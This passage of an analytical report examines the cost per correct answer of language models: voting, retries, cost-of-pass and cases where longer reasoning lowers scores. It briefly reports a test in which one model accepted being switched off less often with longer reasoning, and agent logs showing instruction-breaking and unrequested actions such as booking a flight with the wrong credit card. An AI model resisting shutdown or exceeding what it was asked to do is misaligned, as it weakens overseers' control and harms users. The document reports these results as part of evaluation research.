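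The other requirement is a checker that can recognise a correct answer among wrong ones, such as a test suite or, in formal mathematics, a proof checker. Most questions have neither, and pass@k then measures how often at least one of k answers is correct, which doesn't help a user who has to pick one.

The usual substitutes for checking each answer are majority voting, which returns the most common answer, and a reward model, which is trained to score answers. Brown and colleagues tried both on the MATH competition problems and found that accuracy stopped improving after about 100 attempts. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts cost 100 times as much and raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k from 82.9% to 98.4%. The largest gain in accuracy from any method of choosing an answer was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

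The pass rate from voting levels off because more votes only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time. If no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a large vote will almost always be right. If one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, a large vote will almost always be wrong, which is worse than a single attempt. The limit for voting is therefore the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. In the logs that Bay and Yearick studied, that share was 45%, and voting reached it after about 64 attempts. At least one of the 256 attempts was correct on 88% of problems.

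Voting was still useful there, since a single attempt was correct only about 27% of the time. On harder material, voting can reduce accuracy, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports for small models on most of the hard science problems it tested. Neither the level of agreement among a few answers nor the model's uncertainty about each token reliably predicted which problems voting would hurt.

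Checkers can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same repair, so each extra attempt on those problems was another chance to pass by luck. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the benchmark lists as correct.

### Dividing cost by the chance of success

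With a reliable checker, a buyer can keep trying until an answer passes. Let C be the average cost of an attempt, R its probability of success and N the expected number of attempts. The buyer always pays for one attempt. With probability 1 − R it fails and the buyer is back at the start, so N = 1 + (1 − R)N, which gives N = 1/R. The expected bill is

cost per correct answer = C / R

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, introduced this measure under that name. At 10 cents an attempt, a model that succeeds a quarter of the time costs 40 cents per correct answer. Limiting retries doesn't change this cost for a single task, because the limit reduces the expected spending and the chance of success by the same factor.

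Failed attempts, which C includes, often cost more than successful ones. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) found that failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones and took about four times as long. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run read 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run 81,510. That study calculates cost only over completed runs and reports the completion rate separately. This describes successful runs clearly but understates the cost of getting a correct answer. If successes cost $1, failures cost $1.27 and half of all attempts fail, each correct answer costs $2.27.

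Retrying a cheap model can cost less than running an expensive model once. In mid-2024, Brown and colleagues compared three models on SWE-bench Lite in the same harness.

| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs solved | Total cost | Cost per bug solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

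The comparison counts a bug as solved if any of DeepSeek's five repairs passed the benchmark's tests. A programmer with a new bug usually doesn't have those tests, so 29.6% is an upper limit on the share of bugs such a user would fix this way. The expensive models would also have solved more bugs with five attempts, at five times the cost. The better choice of model can also depend on the task. When Brown and colleagues held computation constant, the smaller of two Llama models solved more problems on three mathematics benchmarks, but the larger one almost always solved more on CodeContests.

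A buyer can also start with a cheap attempt and pay for an expensive one only if the first fails. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested this with several models, starting each at its lowest reasoning effort and retrying its failures once at the highest. If the cheap attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the expensive one costs d, the average cost is c + (1 − p)d, which is less than d when p is greater than c/d. In Smékal's runs of Kimi K3, a typical attempt cost $0.117 at low effort and $0.561 at max, so low effort would need to succeed on more than about 21% of tasks to save money. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because the tasks that fail at low effort are likely to be the ones that cost most at max. The method also needs a reliable checker to decide when to retry.

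### Which models were cheapest

To compare models across a benchmark, Erol and colleagues take the lowest cost per correct answer that any available model achieves on each problem and average these minimums. They call the result the frontier cost-of-pass. It is a single dollar figure, unlike the cost-performance frontier, which is a set of systems.

They also include a human expert as an option and assume that the expert always succeeds, so the expert's cost per correct answer is the fee. A question from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, takes an expert about 35 minutes at $100 an hour, or $58. An AIME problem takes about 12 minutes and costs up to $20. If the models can't solve a problem, or cost more than the expert, the frontier uses the expert's fee.

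The study covered ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025, in three classes. The lightweight models, which cost less than $1 per million tokens, were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o mini. The large models were Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reasoning models were OpenAI's o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model made eight attempts at up to 128 problems from each of six benchmarks. The table gives the result for the best single model in each class, with the expert taking over wherever that was cheaper.

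| Benchmark | Expert alone | Best lightweight | Best large | Best reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | $0.00005 | $0.0007 | $0.0011 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | $3.50 | $0.16 | $0.14 | $0.11 |
| BBQ (questions that test for social bias) | $0.10 | $0.0074 | $0.0062 | $0.011 |
| GPQA Diamond | $58 | $18.58 | $10.43 | $8.07 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | $12 | $1.31 | $0.96 | $0.21 |
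| AIME 2024 | $20 | $10.67 | $8.67 | $2.03 |

Erol and colleagues conclude that lightweight models are the most cost-effective for basic arithmetic, large models for knowledge and reasoning models for difficult mathematics. Their figures only partly support this. Reasoning models were clearly cheapest per correct answer on the two hard mathematics benchmarks, even though an attempt by o1 cost hundreds of times as much as one by a lightweight model. But they were also cheapest on GPQA, which the study classes as a knowledge test, and o3-mini was narrowly ahead on GSM8K, within the margin of error. All ten models are now several generations old, so the results are of little use for deciding which model to buy today.

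In the lower half of the table, most of the cost is the expert's fee. Each o1 attempt at a GPQA question cost about 25 cents, but o1's figure in the table is $8.07. Llama-3.1-8B's figure on AIME is $15.33, which is the cost of paying an expert $20 for each of 23 problems, averaged over all 30. The ranking on hard benchmarks therefore depends mainly on how many problems a model solved at least once in eight attempts, and on the expert's wage. When Erol and colleagues repeated the calculation with Indian wages, failures cost less and lightweight models looked slightly better.

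They also tested whether common ways of spending more per answer lower the cost of a correct one, using only the lightweight and large models. Majority voting with three or four votes gave no improvement on any benchmark. Self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, lowered the frontier by 25% on GPQA and 7% on BBQ but had no effect on the other four. A prompt that made the model estimate a token budget and keep to it did better, saving 67% on GSM8K, 50% on GPQA and 17% on AIME, but almost nothing on MATH-500.

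Voting can't bring the cost per correct answer below C/R. A vote among k attempts costs kC, and it can be right only if at least one attempt is right, which has probability at most kR. Someone with a checker should therefore retry instead of voting. Voting is meant for people without a checker, and C/R doesn't describe their situation.

### Two averages with different answers

Two ways of calculating the cost per correct answer for a whole benchmark can give very different results. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and the model solves half the tasks with probability 0.9 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.01.

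At $1 per attempt, a correct answer costs $1.11 on an easy task with a 90% pass rate and $100 on a hard task with a 1% pass rate. The average of those two costs is $50.56, but dividing $1 by the average pass rate, 45.5%, gives only $2.20.

Both figures are correct, but they apply to different buyers. A buyer who can leave tasks unsolved and makes one attempt at each of the 200 spends $200 and gets 91 correct answers, nearly all to easy tasks, at $2.20 each. A buyer who needs all 200 answers and retries until each is correct will spend about $111 on the easy tasks and $10,000 on the hard ones, or $50.56 per task. The average cost over tasks is always at least as high as the cost calculated from the average pass rate, and the two are equal only if every task has the same success probability.

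Most buyers are in between and allow a few retries before giving up. The next table shows the same example with increasing limits on attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved | Cost per correct answer | Cost of each correct answer added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | $2.20 | $2.20 |
| 2 | 50.5% | $3.06 | $10.91 |
| 3 | 51.4% | $3.97 | $52.66 |
| 10 | 54.8% | $9.74 | $100 |
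| No limit | 100% | $50.56 | $100 |

Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, proved that if tasks differ in difficulty and each attempt costs the same, every retry raises the average cost per correct answer, and each additional correct answer costs at least as much as the one before. Huang then measured the effect using existing records of GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness, with four attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks solved from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per correct answer from $0.70 to $1.32. Each additional solution cost about $3.02 on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth.

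A buyer can decide how many attempts to allow by comparing the value of a solved task with this last set of figures. If a repaired bug is worth $5, a second attempt pays for itself and a third doesn't, even though the average cost after four attempts is only $1.32. The $10.14 figure is the least certain of the three because, with four recorded attempts, a fourth try can add a solution only on the few tasks that the model solved exactly once.

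### Unsolved tasks, wrong answers and reliability

If a model can't solve a task, R is zero and the cost per correct answer is infinite. One such task makes the average over a benchmark infinite, too. Dividing total spending by the number of solved tasks gives a finite number as long as the model solves at least one, but it hides the tasks the model can't solve. Erol and colleagues avoid the infinity by using the expert's cost instead, which creates a sharp jump. An attempt by o3-mini at an AIME problem cost about 2 cents, so one success in eight attempts implies roughly 16 cents per correct answer, while no successes implies $20. Chance can easily produce that difference, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. The sensible remedy is to report the number of unsolved tasks and the number of attempts beside the cost.

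Undetected wrong answers are a more serious problem, because C/R assumes that checking is free and perfect. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, an attempt on the tasks with p = 0.01 passes with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%. The buyer then pays around $17 for an accepted answer instead of $100, but five out of six accepted answers are wrong. On the tasks with p = 0.9, more than 99% of accepted answers are right. Checking errors therefore do the most harm on the tasks that need the most retries, and make those tasks look cheaper than they are.

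Guessing exploits the same weakness. Erol and colleagues set up Llama-3.1-8B to pick a random option on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA, it cost about $0.0002 per correct answer, compared with $8.07 for the best real system, because each guess cost almost nothing and a quarter were right. They suggest defences such as shuffling the options and asking again, requiring several successes in a row, and charging for failures.

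If a person has to check each attempt, C should include the cost of checking. At $5 a check, the $1 attempts above cost $6.67 per correct answer on the easy tasks and $600 on the hard ones. Without any check, the harm from mistakes matters more than the price of tokens. A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and is right 90% of the time costs about 2 cents per correct answer, while one that costs 50 cents and is right 99% of the time costs about 51 cents. But if each mistake costs $10 to fix, the average task costs $1.02 with the first model and $0.60 with the second.

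The number of attempts needed can also be far above average. When p is 0.01, the expected number is 100, but one buyer in twenty will still have no correct answer after 298.

Some uses, such as processing refunds all day, need a system that succeeds every time. The relevant quantity is then p^k, the probability of succeeding on all k attempts, which falls as k grows. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting the same task right 20 times in a row, and one that is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and calculated both the cost per successful attempt and the total cost divided by the number of tasks solved in all 20 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest on the first measure, at 12.7 cents, but third on the second. GPT-6 Astra moved from eighth to second.

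## When extra spending lowers the score

AISI's scoring method prevents its inference scaling curves from falling, but the final answer a user receives sometimes gets worse with higher reasoning effort or a longer run. Published charts make this look more common than it is, because hard tasks, time limits and chance can also make a more expensive setting score lower.

### Reasoning effort in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

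In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. They first released the results in October 2025. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000.

One study compared a lower and a higher reasoning effort for four models, across 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. According to the abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but this overstates the result because the 21 include ties.

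The count is also weak evidence that more effort lowers scores. If effort made no difference and each comparison were equally likely to come out better or worse, at least 21 of 36 would come out worse about 20% of the time. Including ties makes 21 even less surprising.

The comparisons tested only a modest increase in spending. For the three Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and 3.7 Sonnet), higher effort meant up to 4,096 reasoning tokens instead of none, about a quarter of what AISI allowed per call. OpenAI doesn't publish the token budgets for the low and high settings of the fourth model, o4-mini. Still, choosing the higher effort every time would have improved the score in only 15 of 36 cases.

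### Leaving a correct answer behind

Extra reasoning can lower a model's score when the model finds the right answer and then replaces it. McFadyen and colleagues saw this most on HealthBench, where scores dropped when they stopped counting each attempt's best answer. Grading errors probably explain some of the drop, because the highest of several grades is partly luck. In a small pilot, using a second language model to choose among the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

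The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the model does not detect that it has reached a correct answer, so it keeps checking or goes back on its work. Some models even discard a correct answer supplied in the prompt and start reasoning again. According to research summarised in *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), models lengthen their reasoning mainly by revising it.

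A simple calculation shows when revision pays. Suppose each round of revision corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. If a share a of the answers is currently right, one more round changes that share by

f × (1 − a) − b × a

Suppose each extra round of revision corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. A round then raises expected accuracy only if current accuracy is below f / (f + b). With f at 5% and b at 3%, that threshold is 62.5%, so ten more rounds would raise accuracy from 50% to about 57% but lower it from 90% to about 74%. Real values of f and b vary by problem, but in general, the more often a model is already right, the more accuracy it can lose by continuing. A reliable check brings b close to zero, and if b is zero, expected accuracy can't fall.

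Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, report that extra reasoning lowered the scores of two open-weight models. They forced the models to reason for between 500 and 16,000 tokens, adding the word "Wait" when a model tried to stop early and cutting it off at the token limit. On 60 AIME problems, the score of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000.

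These figures don't fit the experiment the paper describes. With one fixed answer to each of 60 problems, scores can only change in steps of 1.67 points, so a fall of 0.9 points would be about half a problem. The paper also counts 61 changes from right to wrong after 8,000 tokens and 43 from wrong to right, which would be a net loss of 18 problems, yet it reports higher accuracy at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000. The paper is therefore poor evidence for the decline, although the idea behind it is plausible.

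### Distractors in the question

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to lower scores. They tested three models from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B.

The simplest task tells the model that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. Between the statement and the question, the prompt includes one to five irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of Python code. The task has 2,500 questions with mathematical distractors and 2,500 with code.

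Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning. As the researchers asked for longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the mathematical distractors and about 80% with the code. OpenAI's o3 held steady with the mathematical distractors and improved with more reasoning on the code, though from a lower starting point. In their reasoning, models that failed often took up the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details.

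Familiar wording caused a similar problem. Another 812 questions resembled famous paradoxes but asked something trivial. One mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse with larger budgets. Adding distractors helped o3, probably by making the paradox harder to recognise.

Extra reasoning can also make a sensible first guess worse. The researchers asked models to predict 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation to the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Giving the models 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades largely corrected this, because they could then test new theories against the examples.

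Longer reasoning also changed models' answers to questions about themselves. On a test of whether a model accepts being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4's share of accepting answers fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning. The share for o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's hardly changed.

The experiments show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The researchers found no decline on standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to school math problems. The effect varied widely between the nine models, all of which are now more than a year old, so current models may behave differently.

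### Running out of time

A model that thinks for longer may reach a limit before it finishes. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard sets a time limit for each task, with a median of 15 minutes. Suppose an agent thinks for 20 seconds before each command at low effort and 60 seconds at high effort. Ignoring the time the commands take, it can issue 45 commands in 15 minutes at low effort but only 15 at high effort. At high effort, it may choose better commands but run out of time to complete the task.

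A limit on turns has the opposite effect. SWE-Bench Pro's leaderboard allows 50 to 250 turns, so thinking longer before each turn costs more money but doesn't use up the limit. The same change in effort can therefore lower the score on one benchmark and raise it on another because their limits differ. Readers usually can't check which limits applied. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 57 didn't state a turn limit and 47 didn't state a time limit.

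Extra reasoning can also lower a score by running into providers' time limits. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzle benchmarks. According to its *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from June 2025, requests repeatedly timed out when the testers allowed more reasoning. Earlier, o3 and o4-mini had left many puzzles unfinished at high effort. They tended to finish the easier ones, The Decoder reported, so a score based only on finished puzzles would have been too high, and the official leaderboard left these partial results out. Under the rule in the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, unfinished tasks count as wrong. A buyer who needs an answer will find that rule fair, but it means a slow connection can lower a capable model's score.

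### Losing track of a long problem

Some problems require a model to keep many facts consistent. Gema and colleagues tested this with 200 logic puzzles, in which clues such as "the designer sits beside the tea drinker" determine who sits where. The largest puzzles take about 6,400 tokens to solve without mistakes, well under the limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens, so the limit doesn't explain the failures.

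The researchers asked for different amounts of reasoning in one experiment and let the models choose how much to reason in another. When the researchers set the budget, Claude Opus 4 improved with a moderate budget, got worse with a larger one and then recovered, while o3's results were too noisy to show a trend on most puzzle sizes. When the models chose, longer answers were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1, and accuracy fell most steeply for DeepSeek R1. The shortest answers worked through the clues in order, while the longest went through one arrangement after another and returned to earlier deductions to question them.

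Agents can lose track in the same way over a long run, as many did in AISI's cyber tests until late 2025.

### Doing more than the task required

Extra work can make a model fail a problem it has already solved, because a benchmark may accept only one form of answer. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of 1,634 agent attempts on three benchmarks. On two of them, AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, over 60% of failed attempts ended in an answer that broke an explicit instruction.

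In AssistantBench, which tests web research, agents are supposed to leave the answer blank if they can't find the information, but the harness instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the benchmark treated the explanation as an answer. In other logs, agents took actions that would be serious in real life, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card.

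In the logs, these errors are associated with failure but not with higher reasoning effort. A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to do something it wasn't asked to do, but no one has measured how much this lowers scores. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for distractors. The survey of reasoning models reports that some models reason even when instructed to answer directly, which at least raises the cost.

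### Why long answers are often wrong

Many studies plot accuracy against answer length and find that long answers are wrong more often. That alone doesn't show that length causes the errors, because hard problems also lead to long answers. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, compared nine models on eight benchmarks and found that reasoning models generally used more tokens on harder problems and solved fewer of them. They warn that a long answer can be a sign that the model is struggling.

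An invented example shows how misleading the plot can be.

| Type of problem | Tokens the model uses | Pass rate | Pass rate if stopped at 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Hard | 10,000 | 30% | 10% |

An extra 8,000 tokens triples the pass rate on hard problems. Limiting answers to 2,000 tokens would lose that gain, even though a chart of these results shows accuracy falling from 90% to 30% as answers get longer.

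In *Know When to Stop* (2026), the small model Nemotron-4B made 32 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems from 2024. Accuracy fell steadily as attempts got longer, and the paper concludes that the extra computation in long attempts is largely unproductive. That doesn't follow, because the comparison mixes easy and hard problems, and hard problems may take longer. The paper's more useful result is that among attempts of similar length, wrong ones contained more fruitless self-questioning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning about what other people know and believe. Errors clustered among the longest answers, most clearly on the most complex benchmark. The paper argues that complexity makes reasoning collapse, but the same pattern would appear if hard questions simply led to long answers.

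Comparing attempts at the same question removes this difference in difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) made this comparison and found that length hardly affected accuracy on easy questions or on those the model almost never solved. On questions it sometimes solved, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of a correct answer, and lower for much shorter or longer answers. Part of that peak may come from the method, which measures every length relative to the correct answers.

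Comparing short and long attempts at the same question can't establish that extra length causes errors, since an attempt may become long because it went wrong early on and the model then had to deal with contradictions. Balachandran and colleagues found large differences in token use between repeated attempts at the same question, including questions that a model always got right. Gema and colleagues found that, with five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. This decline did not appear when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves. They suggest that models manage their own reasoning badly, but the result would also fit attempts that were long because they had already gone wrong.

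To find out whether length itself lowers the score, the tester has to set it. The direct method is to run the same model on the same tasks at several budgets and compare the average scores. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting questions appeared in this kind of test, so it is much better evidence than a chart of answer lengths. Models follow the budget only loosely, but the comparison should still group answers by the budget requested. Grouping them by actual length brings back the original problem, because the model partly chose that length. Asking for more reasoning also changes the prompt, so the wording may cause part of the effect.

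*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes a more precise experiment. The researchers record the model's reasoning on one problem, cut it off after each step, and have the model answer several times from each cut to measure how often it is right. If the model is right 80% of the time after ten steps but 50% after all thirty, the later steps must have caused the loss, because the first ten are the same. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) also tracks correctness from step to step.

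This method is biased because the tester picks the best cut after seeing the results. With only a few answers at each cut, the highest score will be partly luck, so the loss from continuing will look larger than it is. Choosing the cut from half of the answers and measuring the loss on the other half would remove this bias.

Selection can also make extra work look more useful than it is. In the logs that Kapoor and colleagues analysed, agents that checked their results were 13–87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking probably helps, but some of the difference may arise because only agents that have already reached a solution can check it.

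### Was o3-pro worse than o3?

ARC Prize's June 2025 figures include a case where extra spending appeared to lower the score. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 at high effort scored 6.5% at $0.83 a task, while o3-pro, a version of o3 designed to think for longer, scored 4.9% at $7.55 a task, about nine times the cost.

The test set has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so the scores correspond to about eight tasks for o3 and six for o3-pro. Suppose o3 solved the same six tasks as o3-pro and two more. If the systems were equally good, chance alone would give both of those extra tasks to the same system half the time. If the systems solved partly different tasks, a gap of two would be even weaker evidence that o3 is better.

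On the older ARC-AGI-1, o3-pro again scored slightly lower than o3, with 59.3% at $4.16 against 60.8% at $0.50. Timeouts may have caused o3-pro to fail a few tasks, since ARC Prize encountered them at higher reasoning limits. The results are reasonable evidence that the extra spending on o3-pro produced no large improvement on these puzzles, but very weak evidence that it lowered the score. At the much lower scores on ARC-AGI-2, a tester would need about 3,300 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 1.6 points, if the two systems' results were independent.

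## Comparing models at different prices

The cost of an attempt predicts the pass rate much less well across different models than along one model's inference scaling curve.

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated medical consultations. The model questions another language model that plays the patient, orders examinations and records a diagnosis. To pass, it must get the diagnosis right, ask about every topic that the doctors who wrote the case marked as essential, and take every required action. Each model made one attempt per consultation, at medium reasoning effort and a limit of 32 turns. The paper estimated the cost per task of 18 models from token counts and list prices, excluding the cost of the simulated patient and the grader. The table shows five of these 18.

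| Model | Cost per task | Pass rate | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.02 | 7.5% | $0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.09 | 18.9% | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | 28.8% | $0.69 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.30 | 29.4% | $1.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.09 | 24.3% | $4.49 |

Among models that cost up to 30 cents a task, the more expensive ones solved more tasks. GPT-6 Astra cost more than five times as much as Opus 5.5 and solved fewer.

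*InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) ran 22 models on five medical benchmarks, whose tasks include answering doctors' questions, working in a hospital's record system and handling insurance approvals. It averaged the results into an index from 0 to 100, which is not quite a pass rate because two of the benchmarks give partial credit. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 48.9, at $4.12 and $1.68 per task. Kimi K3 scored 37.9 at $1.51, one point higher than GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 36.9 at 6.4 cents, so Kimi K3 cost about 24 times as much. Only five models were on the cost-performance frontier: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For each of the other 17, another model scored at least as well for no more money.

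*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam. Across closed models, mostly from 2025, the correlation between cost and accuracy was 0.45, so a straight-line fit on cost accounts for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. The rank correlation, which compares only the models' order by cost and by accuracy, was higher, at 0.66. This gap would be expected if accuracy flattens as it nears 100%, because more expensive models would then still rank higher but score only slightly better.

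Reasoning effort partly explains the loose link between cost and pass rate on this exam. GPT-5.1 solved 8.8% of the problems when it had to answer immediately and 93.2% at high effort. Park and colleagues found that several mid-priced models with large reasoning budgets were cheaper and more accurate than top models with small budgets. The best performers had similar costs per correct answer, at 6.4 cents for GPT-5.1, 7.3 cents for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.1 cents for Gemini 3 Pro.

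### A benchmark where expensive models did better

Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models Is Shaped by Human Language*, found a much stronger link between cost and score. A molecule can twist into many shapes, called conformers, some more stable than others. For each of 27 molecules, the researchers gave each model the coordinates of every atom in 30 conformers and asked it to rank the conformers by stability, without tools. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance. For the 17 models with recorded costs, R² was 0.82, so a straight-line fit on cost accounts for 82% of the variation in scores.

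Some models were poor value, costing more than others but scoring lower. GPT-5 scored 0.19 for $18.41 over the whole benchmark, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.23 for $1.20. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30 for $48.69, while Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.34 for $26.35. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.66, far higher than the other four, and cost $103.23.

A single expensive model can largely determine how strong such a link looks. GPT-6 Astra was the most expensive of the five models in the medical table above and of the five conformer models just listed. Leaving it out changes R² greatly in both groups.

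| Group of five models | R² with GPT-6 Astra | R² without it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical consultations | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Conformer ranking | 0.87 | 0.32 |

On the consultations, cost predicts the pass rate well only when Astra is excluded. On the conformers, most of the apparent link comes from Astra, which happened to be both the most expensive model and the best. Five models are far too few to estimate a correlation, and Semakin and colleagues picked some of them to illustrate exceptions, so the full set of 17 may be less sensitive to any one model. Still, readers of a cost chart should check whether a high or low R² depends on the most expensive model.

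Cost and score usually rise together in a group that runs from small, weak models to the strongest, but the correlation can disappear among similar models. Scores in *InclusionMed* run from 17.5 to 49.1, so cost and score could be fairly well correlated across all 22 models despite the 24-fold cost gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

The link between price and pass rate weakens when the best scores are close to the maximum. Gemini 3 Pro solved 99.4% of the Korean exam, so no more expensive model could do noticeably better. The best conformer score was 0.66, which left plenty of room for improvement. High scores can't explain the consultation results, where the best model passed fewer than a third.

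The type of task probably also matters. Ranking conformers without tools requires a lot of geometry, which the model has to work through in writing, so longer and more expensive reasoning could plausibly help. Qwen 3.8 27B wrote about four times as much reasoning as Qwen 3.6 27B, a model of the same size, and scored 0.20 against 0.07. Semakin and colleagues note that the two also differ in training, so this comparison can't show that the extra reasoning caused the gain. In the medical consultations, the models already diagnosed 73.6% of cases correctly on average but passed only 13.4%, mostly because they skipped required questions or tests, which extra reasoning about the diagnosis wouldn't fix.

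### Why cost and pass rate come apart

Inference cost depends on both token prices and the number of tokens used, and the list prices in *InclusionMed* make it possible to separate their effects. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20. Including the rates for cached tokens, Kimi K3's prices were 12 to 15 times as high. Since its total cost was 24 times as high, it must also have used the equivalent of 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. The 2.5-fold difference in cost between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 matches the difference in their input and output rates, so price explains most of it.

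Some models score badly because they stop early. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 long engineering and research tasks, such as making a program run faster, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Scores run from 0 for no real improvement to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68 and took a median of 57 steps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.50 and took 12. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted their work after very little exploration and averaged 0.36 and 0.35.

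One of the tasks was to speed up a routine that took 750 milliseconds. Opus 4.6 got it down to 18 milliseconds after 44 rounds of changes and measurements over about 40 minutes. Grok 4.20 measured its work only once before it stopped, although the limit was two hours. A model that stops this early is near the left end of its inference scaling curve.

A model can also have a high inference cost and still score zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored zero on four tasks that involved programming graphics chips. In nine of its 12 attempts, it spent so long reasoning that it took fewer than ten actions before time ran out.

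Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence predicts success better than the quality of the first attempt. As on PostTrainBench, that may be partly because runs that are going well last longer. They also ran four models on 25 of the tasks in other harnesses, one of which included an instruction not to submit the first working version. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.64 in that harness at $2.05 per attempt, compared with 0.21 at $0.40 in a simpler one. That supports the idea that stopping early lowers scores, although the two harnesses differ in other ways. But GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower in the harness with the instruction than in the standard one. Either the instruction didn't make it work longer, or stopping early was not its main problem.

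Prices depend on the market. DeepSeek charges more at peak hours, and the *InclusionMed* figures use those rates, so its models cost less off-peak than the chart shows. Companies also keep older models on sale at prices that no longer reflect how they compare with rivals. Grok 4.3 cost five times as much per output token as GPT-6 Luna but came 21st of 22, while Luna came 15th. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash cost less than a third as much per output token as the slightly older V4 Pro but came sixth, while V4 Pro came 14th.

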